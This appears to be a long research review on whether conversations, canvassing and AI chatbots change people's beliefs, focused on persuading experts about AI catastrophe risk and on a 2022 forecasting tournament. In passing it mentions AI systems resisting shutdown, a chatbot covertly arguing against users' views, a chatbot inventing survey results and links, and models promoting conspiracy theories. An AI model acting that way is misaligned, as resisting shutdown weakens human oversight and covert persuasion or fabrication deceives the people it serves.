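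Researchers may also misremember their earlier views. Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, asked people to recall what they had believed before reading a text, and their recollections leaned towards what they believed afterwards. A researcher whose view had shifted might therefore report no change. Someone who was worried all along might also report one, the error Graham and Coppock documented. We can't assume these errors cancel out.

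There was also no comparison group, so a researcher who had become more worried by the follow-up might have done so without speaking to Gates. Between the interviews and the follow-up, Google and DeepMind announced several striking systems, including PaLM, a language model, and Gato, which could chat, play video games and control a robot arm. In April and May, forecasters on the site Metaculus also came to expect a weak form of general AI sooner.

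The reports of new action are more concrete, but they don't fit well with what people had said they would do. Thirteen researchers expressed interest in alignment research during the interview. Eleven of them answered the follow-up, and none reported new action. Of the 12 people who did report new action, seven had said they would not work on alignment, and the other five had no recorded answer. With so few people, this may be a fluke. If the 11 interested researchers had been as likely to act as those who had said no (25%), there would be about a 4% chance that none of them would report new action. Even so, an interviewer should not count expressions of interest as successes.

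### Arkose's calls

Gates later founded Arkose, a nonprofit that offered calls to experienced machine learning professionals. Between December 2023 and June 2025, its staff spoke to 311 of them for an average of 37 minutes, and 96% had only one call. The staff introduced catastrophic risks from AI, explained how safety research related to the person's own field, and suggested jobs, funding or people to contact.

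Of those who gave feedback straight after their first call, 78% said it had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. Only 52% gave feedback, so if the call accelerated none of the rest, the share for all participants is about 41%. Most of the reported gains were also small. When 86 people had answered, Arkose reported that 62% of them felt an acceleration of up to three months and 14% one of three to 12 months, while three people reported a significant change of trajectory. The result doesn't seem to have depended on the interviewer, since 79% reported acceleration after calls with Gates and 76% after calls with Victoria Brook, who took over as director.

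Acceleration is a poor measure of whether these calls changed people's minds, because many of the participants were already moving into the field. About 62% of the first 300 or so calls came from cold emails to conference authors, and Arkose judged that 46% of the people on those calls had no prior knowledge of AI safety. The others came through referrals, training programs or their own applications and generally knew more. Someone who already planned to switch to safety research could truthfully say that a list of funders had saved them two months, even if their risk estimate hadn't changed. Only 2.3% of the people Arkose emailed responded, so even those with no prior knowledge of the subject were unusually willing to discuss it.

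There is little evidence about the longer-term effects of these conversations. In a funding application written after 223 calls, Arkose reported results from 12 people who had filled in a form six months after their call. Five had applied for new jobs because of the call, and three had done research they would not otherwise have done. These are real changes in behavior, but people whose careers had changed were probably the most likely to return the form. Arkose also acknowledged that some people had found its calls actively unhelpful, though it believed such cases were rare.

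Arkose closed in 2025 because it ran out of money. It had applied to all the major funders of this kind of work, and several said it was close to meeting their bar, but most gave little or no explanation. Arkose guessed that funders might have feared that clumsy outreach would put senior researchers off AI safety. That fear is reasonable, and feedback from half the participants can't rule out such harm, but the closure is little evidence of whether the calls changed anyone's beliefs.

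### A practitioner's account

*Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022) draws on 100 to 200 conversations Hobbhahn had during a master's degree and doctorate in Tübingen. Most of the conversations were with PhD students, and they ranged from brief chats beside a poster to long discussions. Hobbhahn kept no systematic record, so the account consists of impressions, but they cover more people than Gates's interviews and some come from trial and error.

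His main advice was to explain the problem without trying to convert anyone. When he tried to convince people, he was less willing to take their criticism seriously, and nearly every conversation felt like a failure because hardly anyone changes their life after one talk. Listeners may also resent being the target of a campaign. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compares academics' old distrust of the alignment community to people's suspicion of religious recruiters.

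Hobbhahn also found that people took him less seriously when he started with extinction. They responded better to a technical problem, such as the difficulty of understanding what happens inside a neural network. Like 17 of Gates's interviewees, most people he met worried more about deliberate misuse, for instance a government using AI for surveillance, than about systems with unintended goals. After some discussion, they usually agreed that the danger from unintended goals was less far-fetched than it had sounded.

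One reader objected that avoiding the topic of extinction would lead academics to think AI safety is about fairness or self-driving cars. Hobbhahn replied that many of his conversations did reach the topic, but only after about half an hour. The objection still matters for research on risk estimates, because a shorter conversation might persuade a researcher that interpretability is important without changing their estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

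In Hobbhahn's experience, postdocs and professors were the most dismissive, perhaps because their status depended on their current field or because they had watched earlier waves of AI hype collapse. Hobbhahn had spoken to only a handful of professors, though, and warned against relying on this pattern. Gates (2022), in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, expected established researchers to need more dialogue, because a new idea has to fit into their more developed views. But Gates's interviewees who accepted both arguments had a higher average h-index (a measure of how much a researcher has published and how often others cite it) than those who did not.

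Hobbhahn was more confident that even people who accepted that AI safety was a very serious problem, and knew they could contribute, rarely changed what they did. Many preferred to redescribe their existing work as safety research, which is understandable for a PhD student who needs publications. By the time of a later comment, he was talking mostly to lawmakers, journalists and members of civil society, but he still estimated that probably fewer than one in ten spread the message or meaningfully changed their actions.

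### A randomized version

Researchers have run randomized trials of long conversations on other subjects, and Gates's format would be easy to adapt for one. The organizers would send neutral invitations, as Gates did, and ask everyone who accepted for their probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, with the term defined in writing. They would then randomly assign each person to a conversation about AI risk or to an equally long and friendly one about another aspect of AI, with the same interviewer.

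Comparing these calls with friendly conversations that leave out the arguments matters because Gates thought an interviewer's manner affects how open people are, regardless of how strong the arguments are, and compared this to the relationship in therapy. A waiting list would be easier, since Arkose could have delayed some calls at random, but it would not separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of enjoying an hour's attention. A third group should talk to an equally well-prepared skeptic. If that group's estimates fell by as much as the first group's rose, researchers would be moving towards the views of whoever they had just talked to.

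Someone other than the interviewer would ask for the probability again a day later and six months later, without reminding people of their first answer. If the organizers also wanted to ask whether the conversation had changed anything, they should ask for the current estimate first, because Graham and Coppock found that people exaggerate a change in their opinion less when they state the opinion first. The organizers would need to count each person in the group the lottery had assigned that person to, including people who became frustrated and left early.

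Such a trial could be fairly modest in size. Suppose individual estimates drift between surveys with a standard deviation of 1 in log odds. Splitting 97 people into two groups would then usually be enough to detect an effect that multiplied the odds of catastrophe by about 1.8, which would move someone from 5% to 8.5%. With 311 people, the detectable factor falls to about 1.4, if everyone answers the final survey. Arkose put its costs at about $1,000 a call, so 300 conversations would cost about $300,000, compared with the $225,000 that Open Philanthropy offered for six essays.

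## Controlled experiments on deep canvassing and fact-based dialogue

Researchers have run many randomized trials of persuasive conversations about immigration, transgender rights, conspiracy theories and economic policy, and some surveyed participants again months later. Most tested either deep canvassing or fact-based dialogue. Deep canvassing is a long, non-judgmental conversation in which both people share personal experiences. In fact-based dialogue, someone explains what they believe and then receives evidence against it, usually from a chatbot. The participants were members of the public, so the trials don't directly show what would change an expert's risk estimate. But they are much better evidence of cause and effect than Gates's interviews, which had no comparison group.

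### How deep canvassing works

*Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) describes how canvassers talked to American voters about unauthorized immigrants. The canvasser knocks unannounced, asks for the voter's view on a policy and asks what considerations the voter sees on each side. The canvasser then talks about an immigrant they know and asks the voter to recall a time when someone showed them compassion they badly needed.

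Throughout the conversation, the canvasser shows curiosity and passes no judgment, even on hostile remarks. The canvasser asks questions that invite the voter to work out what the stories imply, and waits until afterwards to correct common misconceptions and explain their own support for more welcoming policies. At the end, the canvasser asks whether the voter's opinion has changed and why. The conversation takes about ten minutes.

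The last question is part of the treatment, because saying aloud that you have changed your mind may strengthen the change. Researchers measure the effect with separate online surveys that voters don't connect with the visit, which largely removes the politeness problem in Gates's interviews.

Kalla and Broockman think people resist arguments partly because conceding means admitting a mistake and feeling manipulated. A story is harder to argue with than a claim, and changing your mind is less embarrassing in front of someone who hasn't criticized you.

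### Field trials

The first famous result about such conversations was unreliable. In 2014, *Science* published a paper by LaCour and Green reporting that a short conversation could have a lasting effect on opinions about gay marriage. Broockman and Kalla found problems with the study when they tried to repeat it. According to Retraction Watch's *Science advances incrementally* (2016), LaCour admitted to falsifying some details, including some about the data collection. *Science* retracted the paper in May 2015. PBS reported that LaCour disputed the accusations but said the original data no longer existed.

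Broockman and Kalla then ran their own trial in Miami, published in 2016, and followed it with three larger ones. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. An effect of 0.16 would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 56th.

| Conversation | Voters reached | Average effect | Last survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transgender people, at the door (Miami) | 501 | 0.16 | 3 months |
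| Immigrants, stories and arguments | 2,374 in three groups | 0.08 | about 4.5 months |
| Immigrants, arguments only | (same trial) | 0.02, indistinguishable from zero | about 4.5 months |
| Transgender people, participants' stories and a video | 1,858 in three groups | 0.08 | 1 month |
| Transgender people, video story only | (same trial) | 0.08 | 1 month |
| Transgender people, by phone | 2,637 | 0.04 | 1 month |

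These averages include voters who answered the door or the phone but declined to talk. Among those who started the full conversation about immigrants, the estimated effect was 0.12. In that trial, the share of pro-immigrant policies that voters strongly supported rose from 29% to 33%.

The immigration trial is the most useful of the four because it compared conversations with and without stories. Adding stories raised the effect by 0.06 standard deviations, a statistically significant difference. The conversations with stories were also longer (11 minutes versus five), so the extra attention may have contributed. Kalla and Broockman doubt this because longer conversations worked no better than shorter ones in the next trial.

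That next trial also showed that voters don't have to tell a story themselves, because a video of a transgender woman describing her experience had a similar effect. In *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, Kalla and Broockman (2023) tried to separate the effects of different uses of stories and found evidence that hearing about someone else's experience helps. Kalla told The Assembly, a North Carolina news outlet, that the canvasser's own story matters most.

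Some trials found smaller or shorter-lived effects. *Can Deep Canvassing Promote Anti-Carceral Attitudes?*, a 2025 field experiment, tested conversations about sending fewer people to jail. Support was higher one week later, but little of the effect remained after people heard an opposing message or after six months. The later trials of conversations about transgender people had at most half the effect of the Miami trial. Kalla and Broockman had predicted a smaller effect because the organizations involved had less experience with long conversations.

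### An AI as the canvasser

Deep canvassing is expensive because it takes trained people. In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues tested whether a language model could do it instead. They randomly assigned about 1,100 US adults to talk with an AI about either immigration or smartphones. Immediately afterwards, the immigration group showed less prejudice (by 0.12 standard deviations) and more support for pro-immigration policies (by 0.14).

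The paper's versions differ slightly. An earlier one, *Deep canvassing using AI*, reports 1,111 participants instead of 1,108 and effects of 0.13 and 0.15. It also reports that 30–40% of the initial effects remained after five weeks, in the middle of the 2024 election campaign. The later version's abstract mentions only one lasting effect, a 2.56-point reduction in prejudice on a 100-point scale. The safest conclusion is that a small reduction in prejudice lasted and that the evidence for a lasting change in policy views is weaker.

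The researchers also looked for parts of the transcripts that correlated with attitude change. The strongest predictor was a sequence in which the AI asked about the participant's experience of immigration, the participant admitted having none, and the AI told a concrete story about an immigrant. Exchanges of information alone did not predict change. This fits the field trials, but the researchers did not randomly assign the sequence, so people who readily admit they lack experience may be easier to persuade whatever they hear next.

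*Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?* (Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues, 2026) reports less durable effects from a chatbot that tailored its case for transgender rights to each participant's moral values. The chatbot raised support by 0.09 to 0.29 standard deviations, depending on the question, but the gains were much smaller a week later.

### Facts against conspiracy theories

Psychologists have often explained belief in conspiracy theories by the needs it satisfies, which would mean that evidence can't change it. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier attempts to persuade believers had failed because the evidence was too weak or too general. Different believers rely on different claims, and few human debunkers know enough to answer them all.

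Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and rated their belief from 0 to 100. GPT-4 Turbo then gave them evidence against that theory over three rounds of conversation, while a control group talked with it about something else. Belief fell by about 20% on average, even among people with deeply entrenched views, and the reduction persisted two months later. Participants also became less inclined to believe conspiracy theories that the conversation had not covered.

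*Science* later attached an expression of concern to the paper because of inconsistencies in the dataset, as Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports. In September 2026 Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data, with 2,044 people in the main analyses, and the headline results held. Only the smaller of the two studies, with 748 people after the correction, included the two-month follow-up.

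Later work supports the immediate effect. Across nine trials, dialogues with AI reduced conspiracy beliefs by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, according to a review cited in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The messenger's identity does not seem to explain the effect. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the dialogues also worked on people who thought they were talking to a human. A separate team's paper, *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), concluded that chatbots succeed even though people recognize them as AI.

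How much the tailoring matters is less clear. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of AI dialogue on 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. One tailored the information to the person's claim, the other also appealed to their values, and they worked about equally well. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes another experiment, in which Argyle and colleagues tried to change views on immigration and school curricula. A single generic paragraph did as well as a message tailored to the reader's background or a six-turn debate. Reflective questions borrowed from therapy, which resemble the listening part of deep canvassing, often did worst. Perhaps tailoring helps when someone has an unusual reason for a belief but adds little when most people on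 one side rely on the same few arguments.

### AI against expert human persuaders

These trials leave open whether a skilled person could do as well as an AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in text conversations about ten UK policies. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes.

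Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, conversations with ordinary online workers moved people by 4.7 points, with professional canvassers from a fundraising firm by 6.9, and with the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 7.2. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people by 8.3 points on topics they had chosen, after eight hours of paid preparation. The AI systems still moved people more, by about 13 points. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had outperformed them narrowed the gap but did not close it.

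The AI's main advantage seems to have been how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match, it did no better than the coached debaters. These limits also cut its checkable claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Across the 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of such claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

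This correlation is striking, but it doesn't prove that the claims themselves persuaded people. A long, confident reply may impress people who barely read it. Participants were also bad at telling true claims from false ones, and were persuaded about equally by both.

### Open and covert persuasion

Velez and colleagues tested the effect of arguments made in passing. They built a chatbot for 3,160 people to use in everyday life. For eight weeks, one group's version quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Another group used an ordinary version and then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

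The covert arguments shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points. Four in ten people in the covert group never encountered an argument about UBI, but this explains only part of the difference. Among people who encountered one because the chatbot was instructed to make it, the estimated effect was still only about 0.07 standard deviations.

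The comparison somewhat exaggerates the open conversation's advantage. Velez and colleagues measured its effect immediately, while many people in the covert group had seen their last argument days or weeks before the final survey. The open conversation also contained about four times as many words about UBI. Even so, the experiment suggests that someone can come across a subject repeatedly without thinking much about it. AI researchers who often see passing mentions of catastrophic risk may never have spent half an hour on the argument.

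### When stories help and when facts do

In Kalla and Broockman's experiments, arguments without stories had no detectable effect, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found that people who relied mainly on stories, shared values or listening were no more persuasive than those who relied on facts. The amount of information people received may help explain the difference. A chatbot making 37 checkable claims is a much stronger test of facts than a canvasser repeating familiar talking points for five minutes. Hackenburg's persuaders also chose their own approach, so the comparison between stories and facts was not randomized.

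The kind of belief probably matters too. Someone's belief that the US government staged the September 11 attacks may rest on the claim that burning jet fuel cannot melt steel, and they can learn that steel loses much of its strength well below its melting point. Dislike of immigrants, by contrast, may not depend on any one claim that a canvasser could correct. But the two kinds of belief are not fully separate. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues found in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* that evidence against such theories also improved attitudes towards Jews.

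Stories may have longer-lasting effects than other kinds of persuasion. *Durable attitude change using active processing*, a 2025 thesis from the University of Waterloo, tested a chatbot that argued for legal kidney markets and free trade. The chatbot either appealed to consequences, moral rules or emotion, or told a story. All four approaches worked at first, but after seven weeks only the stories still had a detectable effect. This does not establish that the stories' effects lasted longer, because the true effects of the four approaches may have been similar. People who remembered the conversation vividly had changed their attitudes more, while accurate memory of the argument made no difference.

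The evidence modestly supports, as a rule of thumb, using facts when a belief depends on claims the person has never seen challenged, and stories when the person knows the arguments but feels defensive.

### Persuasion and accuracy

A method that changes minds does not necessarily make people's beliefs more accurate. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to argue for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. The models could substantially raise or lower belief among the 3,996 American participants. Telling a model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and a later correction could reverse the increase in belief.

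People may judge claims more accurately after hearing both sides than after hearing one. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people with strong views about COVID-19 judge whether claims about it were true. With one AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time, their accuracy went from 61% to 60%. With two advisers on opposite sides, it rose from 63% to 70%. The benefit was clearest among people with mainstream views. Among skeptics, the advantage of two advisers over one was small enough to be due to chance.

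In those studies the researchers knew which claims were true, but nobody knows the true risk of AI catastrophe. A trial showing that a chatbot raised or lowered experts' estimates would therefore be no evidence about how high the risk is.

### How long the effects last

Most of the effects shrank, though at very different rates.

| Conversation | First measurement | Later measurement |
|---|---|---|
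| Canvassing on immigration policy (Kalla and Broockman) | 0.11 SD after about a week | 0.08 SD after about 4.5 months |
| AI deep canvassing (*Deep canvassing using AI*) | 0.13 and 0.15 SD immediately | 30–40% of that after five weeks |
| AI praising social media (Velez and colleagues) | 0.17 SD | 0.10 SD three weeks later |
| AI on UK policies (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 12.9 points immediately | 1.9 points after 5–10 months |
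| Humans on UK policies (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 7.3 points immediately | 0.4 points after 5–10 months, indistinguishable from zero |

The canvassing effects look unusually durable, but Kalla and Broockman first surveyed voters days after the conversation. If half the initial effect had vanished overnight, their surveys would have missed it. Most of the chatbot trials took their first measurement within minutes, when the arguments were fresh, so a similar early drop would appear as a decline in their follow-up results.

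Effects on behavior faded as well. In another experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, and professional canvassers raised them by about 7 pence. When the researchers offered participants a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

### What carries over to experts' risk estimates

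None of these trials included AI researchers or measured anyone's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. The closest measure is the 0–100 rating in the conspiracy studies, but it measures belief in a claim about the past, and a rating of 20 may not mean that the participant sees a one-in-five chance that the claim is true.

Suppose the effects did carry over, and that experts' estimates have a standard deviation of 2 in log odds. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations, typical of deep canvassing, would move someone from 5% to about 6%. An effect of 0.4, closer to what an open conversation with a chatbot achieves, would move them to 10.5%. The larger effect would close about a seventh of the initial 5.8 log-odds gap between the skeptics and the concerned in the 2023 project, before any of the effect faded.

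Facts are probably less persuasive to experts, because facts persuade partly by being new and people who have studied AI risk already know many of them. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less). These participants were all members of the public, and the difference in knowledge between them and specialists is much larger than the difference between the two groups. At the Harvard talk, most of the self-described experts did not change their estimates.

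The dispute about AI also has fewer facts that could settle it. An experiment can show that a current system resists being switched off, which might surprise a researcher who thought this impossible. But it can't show whether a much more capable system would do the same, or whether society would respond in time. The skeptics in 2023 already expected AI to become very capable, so evidence of rapid progress would mostly confirm what they believed. Fact-based dialogue seems more promising for the many machine learning researchers who have never heard the basic arguments on either side.

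The role of stories is less clear, because no one can describe living through an AI catastrophe. A researcher could explain how they came to worry about AI, or why they stopped, and this might make a colleague more willing to listen. But a personal story is rarely much evidence about a probability, so we should be suspicious if one moved an expert's estimate of the risk from 1% to 10%.

The non-judgmental manner of deep canvassing is probably easier to transfer to experts. An expert who has publicly dismissed AI risk, or built a career on warning about it, has more to lose by admitting a mistake than a voter does. Hobbhahn's experience supports this, since his conversations went better when he stopped trying to convert people. But Kalla and Broockman did not test non-judgmental listening separately from the stories, so we don't know how much it would achieve alone.

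### A chatbot and a canvasser on AI risk

People have started using both approaches to talk to the public about AI risk, but without controlled tests. *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* (MikhailSamin, 2025) presents a chatbot built to answer objections to the idea that AI could kill everyone. The chatbot asks users to rate how helpful a reply was, on a scale from "not at all" to "completely changed my mind". The first 24 ratings had a median of 5 out of 10 and an average of 4.46.

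A 5 on that scale might mean that the chatbot partly changed someone's mind or that its answer was moderately useful. One person gave a zero because they already agreed, and some AI safety researchers gave positive ratings although they were presumably already convinced. The figures include only people who chose to rate the chatbot. One commenter found that it had made up a survey result and linked to pages that did not exist. Its creator acknowledged that it makes up such details but said that most conversations are about the arguments. False claims were persuasive in Hackenburg's experiments, so good ratings would be weak evidence of accuracy.

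In 2026 a volunteer campaigning for Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in New York who favors AI safety measures, reported that voters were surprisingly willing to discuss losing control of AI. About 90% of the people who stopped to talk stayed for the full conversation. The volunteer had canvassed for about 160 hours since 2020 and had never seen such interest in an issue. That impression has some value, but the volunteer personally judged the effect of each conversation, never followed up with voters, and avoided asking whether they feared extinction more than unemployment. One reader pointed out that people who worry about "loss of control" may just mean that companies and governments control AI and ordinary people don't.

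## The 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risk

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Unlike the persuasion trials with members of the public, it recruited experts and asked for probabilities of catastrophe, but it had no control group. The 169 participants were 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other risks, and 80 superforecasters. They had months to persuade each other and could earn money by doing so. They made their last forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

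### From private forecasts to mixed teams

Karger, who helped run the tournament, described its four stages to Rodriguez and Harris. Participants first made forecasts without seeing anyone else's. They then revised their forecasts in teams made up either of superforecasters or of experts from all the fields. In the third stage, the organizers merged these teams so that superforecasters and experts could argue with each other directly. Finally, each team looked at other teams' forecasts and could update once more. Participants explained their forecasts at every stage, and the tournament produced more than five million words of reasoning and debate.

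Participants estimated the chances of catastrophe and of human extinction from several sources by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each also answered some of 45 shorter-range questions, such as how much the most expensive AI training run would cost. The team spent about six months writing definitions, because "AI risk" in earlier estimates had meant anything from a bad effect to human extinction. They defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. This is much less severe than an existential catastrophe, but a permanent loss of control to AI that killed few people would count as neither a catastrophe nor an extinction.

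To encourage persuasion, the organizers had teammates vote on who wrote the most useful comments and explanations, and paid cash prizes to those who did well. Votes are an imperfect measure of persuasion, because teammates may find an explanation useful without changing their estimates.

### Paying now for a forecast about 2100

A tournament normally rewards people once the outcome is known, which doesn't work for a question about 2100. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed rewarding forecasters for predicting each other's forecasts. The organizers divide people with good track records into separate teams, and each person predicts the other team's median forecast. The smaller the prediction's squared distance from that median, the larger the prize. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, planned to pair long-range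 questions with reciprocal scoring questions so that forecasters would get feedback within days.

Forecasters who are rewarded for giving the same answer might coordinate on a lazy one. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Once they agree on any of these numbers, nobody can gain by changing their answer alone. But suppose Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious work, and everyone expects serious work to lead to the same number. Bob and Charlie can then win only by doing the work too.

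That last assumption is doubtful for AI risk, where people who have studied the question closely still disagree. A worried expert who wants the prize should predict what the superforecasters will say, even if the expert thinks they are badly wrong. The tournament therefore collected participants' own estimates as well as their predictions of other people's estimates. The prize for predicting others gave participants a reason to understand the other side, but only an indirect reason to get their own estimates for 2100 right.

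Reciprocal scoring also gives people a reason to ignore evidence that the other team won't have. The 2021 paper's answer is to use large teams. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Large teams help less with an expert's judgment about how AI systems behave, which may take years of experience to acquire.

The method did well in a randomized experiment on questions with known answers. People scored on how well they predicted other forecasters' answers were about as accurate as people scored on the real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group with no incentive for accuracy. Nobody can yet run that experiment on questions about 2100. The 2022 plan recommended treating scores of this kind "warily, as imperfect proxies" for accuracy.

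### What the two groups predicted

The table gives each group's median estimate of the chance of each outcome by 2100. For AI and nuclear war, the experts are specialists in that risk.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| AI extinction | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Nuclear extinction | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | about the same | about 1 |
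| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |

Experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI in percentage points, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023). In relative terms, however, they disagreed almost as much about extinction from nuclear war as about extinction from AI, with gaps of 2.0 and 2.1 in log odds. An explanation of their disagreement that applies only to AI is therefore probably incomplete.

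People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons. They may have seen the world as generally fragile, or they may have used larger numbers for unlikely events. The near-identical estimates for natural extinction count somewhat against the second explanation. Karger took them as a sign that experts do not exaggerate every risk, and pointed out that forecasters can base asteroid estimates on a long historical record.

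The two groups were closer on what AI would be able to do. Experts expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of capabilities, by 2046, and superforecasters by 2060. Experts expected AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038, and superforecasters by 2050. But experts gave a 25% chance that world economic output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2–3%. The superforecasters evidently expected capable AI to change the world much more slowly than the experts did.

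Different expectations about when AGI will arrive explain only part of the gap in risk estimates. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.225%, or 1% if AGI arrives by 2070. Even the 1% figure was a third of the AI experts' earlier estimate, which did not assume AGI by 2070.

Despite all this, the groups had similar priorities. When the organizers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the risks, both groups gave the largest share to AI. The superforecasters ranked nuclear war first only when asked, after the tournament, how to spend $50 billion in a world where nobody was working on any of these risks. They did not need higher risk estimates to favor putting the next dollar into AI safety.

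### How little the estimates moved

*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports "minimal convergence" after four months of discussion. According to the institute's announcement, few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Participants may have agreed more on shorter-range questions, but the organizers couldn't measure this because too few people had given both an early and a late forecast on them.

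Dropout also complicates the results. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute announcement put it at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. If the experts who left were unusually worried or unusually calm, their departure could have moved the experts' median without anyone changing their mind, or hidden a real change in opinion.

In their published paper on the tournament, Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and could do so more freely on questions about the distant future because nobody would soon prove them wrong. They note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not the short term, and overestimated how worried others were.

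This evidence is weaker than it looks. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous in the 2050s should give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Overestimating how much other people worry doesn't show that someone misjudges AI. Skeptics also couldn't be proved wrong any time soon, so they faced the same temptation.

The participants who were best at predicting other participants' estimates gave lower estimates of every risk. They may have had better judgment, but if most participants gave low estimates, anyone who also gave low estimates could predict the others well just by assuming they agreed.

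### What participants and critics thought went wrong

Damien Laird, who took part, blamed falling engagement. Other participants' comments on the institute's announcement make his explanation plausible. One spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waited more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the details. Their teammates were "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another had often changed their mind in conversation but could not remember doing so in a comment thread, and had wanted to set up calls.

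Some of the forecasts were also careless. One participant recalled that only about a third of their group joined the discussion, and that one member insisted humanity could end only if God decided to end it. Another participant saw people give an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible because anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050.

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most of the others, thought few participants could make the case for AI risk. In his experience, the discussion mostly stopped being useful after a couple of weeks, but it continued for almost three months. The organizers asked people to work on at least 15 questions each, but McCluskey would have preferred to concentrate on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability.

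Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was another round of hype, and McCluskey couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who found it mysterious how an AI could ever understand cause and effect. McCluskey referred him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed mathematical methods for reasoning about causes, and the problem began to seem solvable. This is only one case, but it resembles the conspiracy experiments, where a specific answer to a person's own objection often helped.

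The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that participants had spent too little time on a hard argument. His explanation and McCluskey's fit the results somewhat better than Laird's. If low engagement were the cause, as in Laird's explanation, the most active participants should have been more willing than the rest to change their views, but few of them did. Laird could still be right, since even an active participant learns little from opponents who have stopped replying.

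Who took part may also have mattered. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so a superforecaster could suspect that the experts' agreement came partly from their social circle. Three superforecasters told Karger that they were declining to take part because they thought the experts were wrong. Karger also thought that some of the most worried experts might have stayed out because they preferred to spend the time reducing the risks. These absences would have made the two groups' views look closer than they are.

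The reading material may also have influenced participants' estimates. It listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of them exactly 5%. One participant, whose own estimate of AI extinction was 22%, suspected that others had treated the philosopher Toby Ord's 10% estimate as the most pessimistic respectable answer and had not wanted to exceed it.

The Forecasting Research Institute designed a follow-up study, the 2023 adversarial collaboration, to test whether more time and better engagement would reduce the disagreement between the two sides.

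### The 2025 accuracy check

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute published a report on the accuracy of the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes.

| AI outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
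| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

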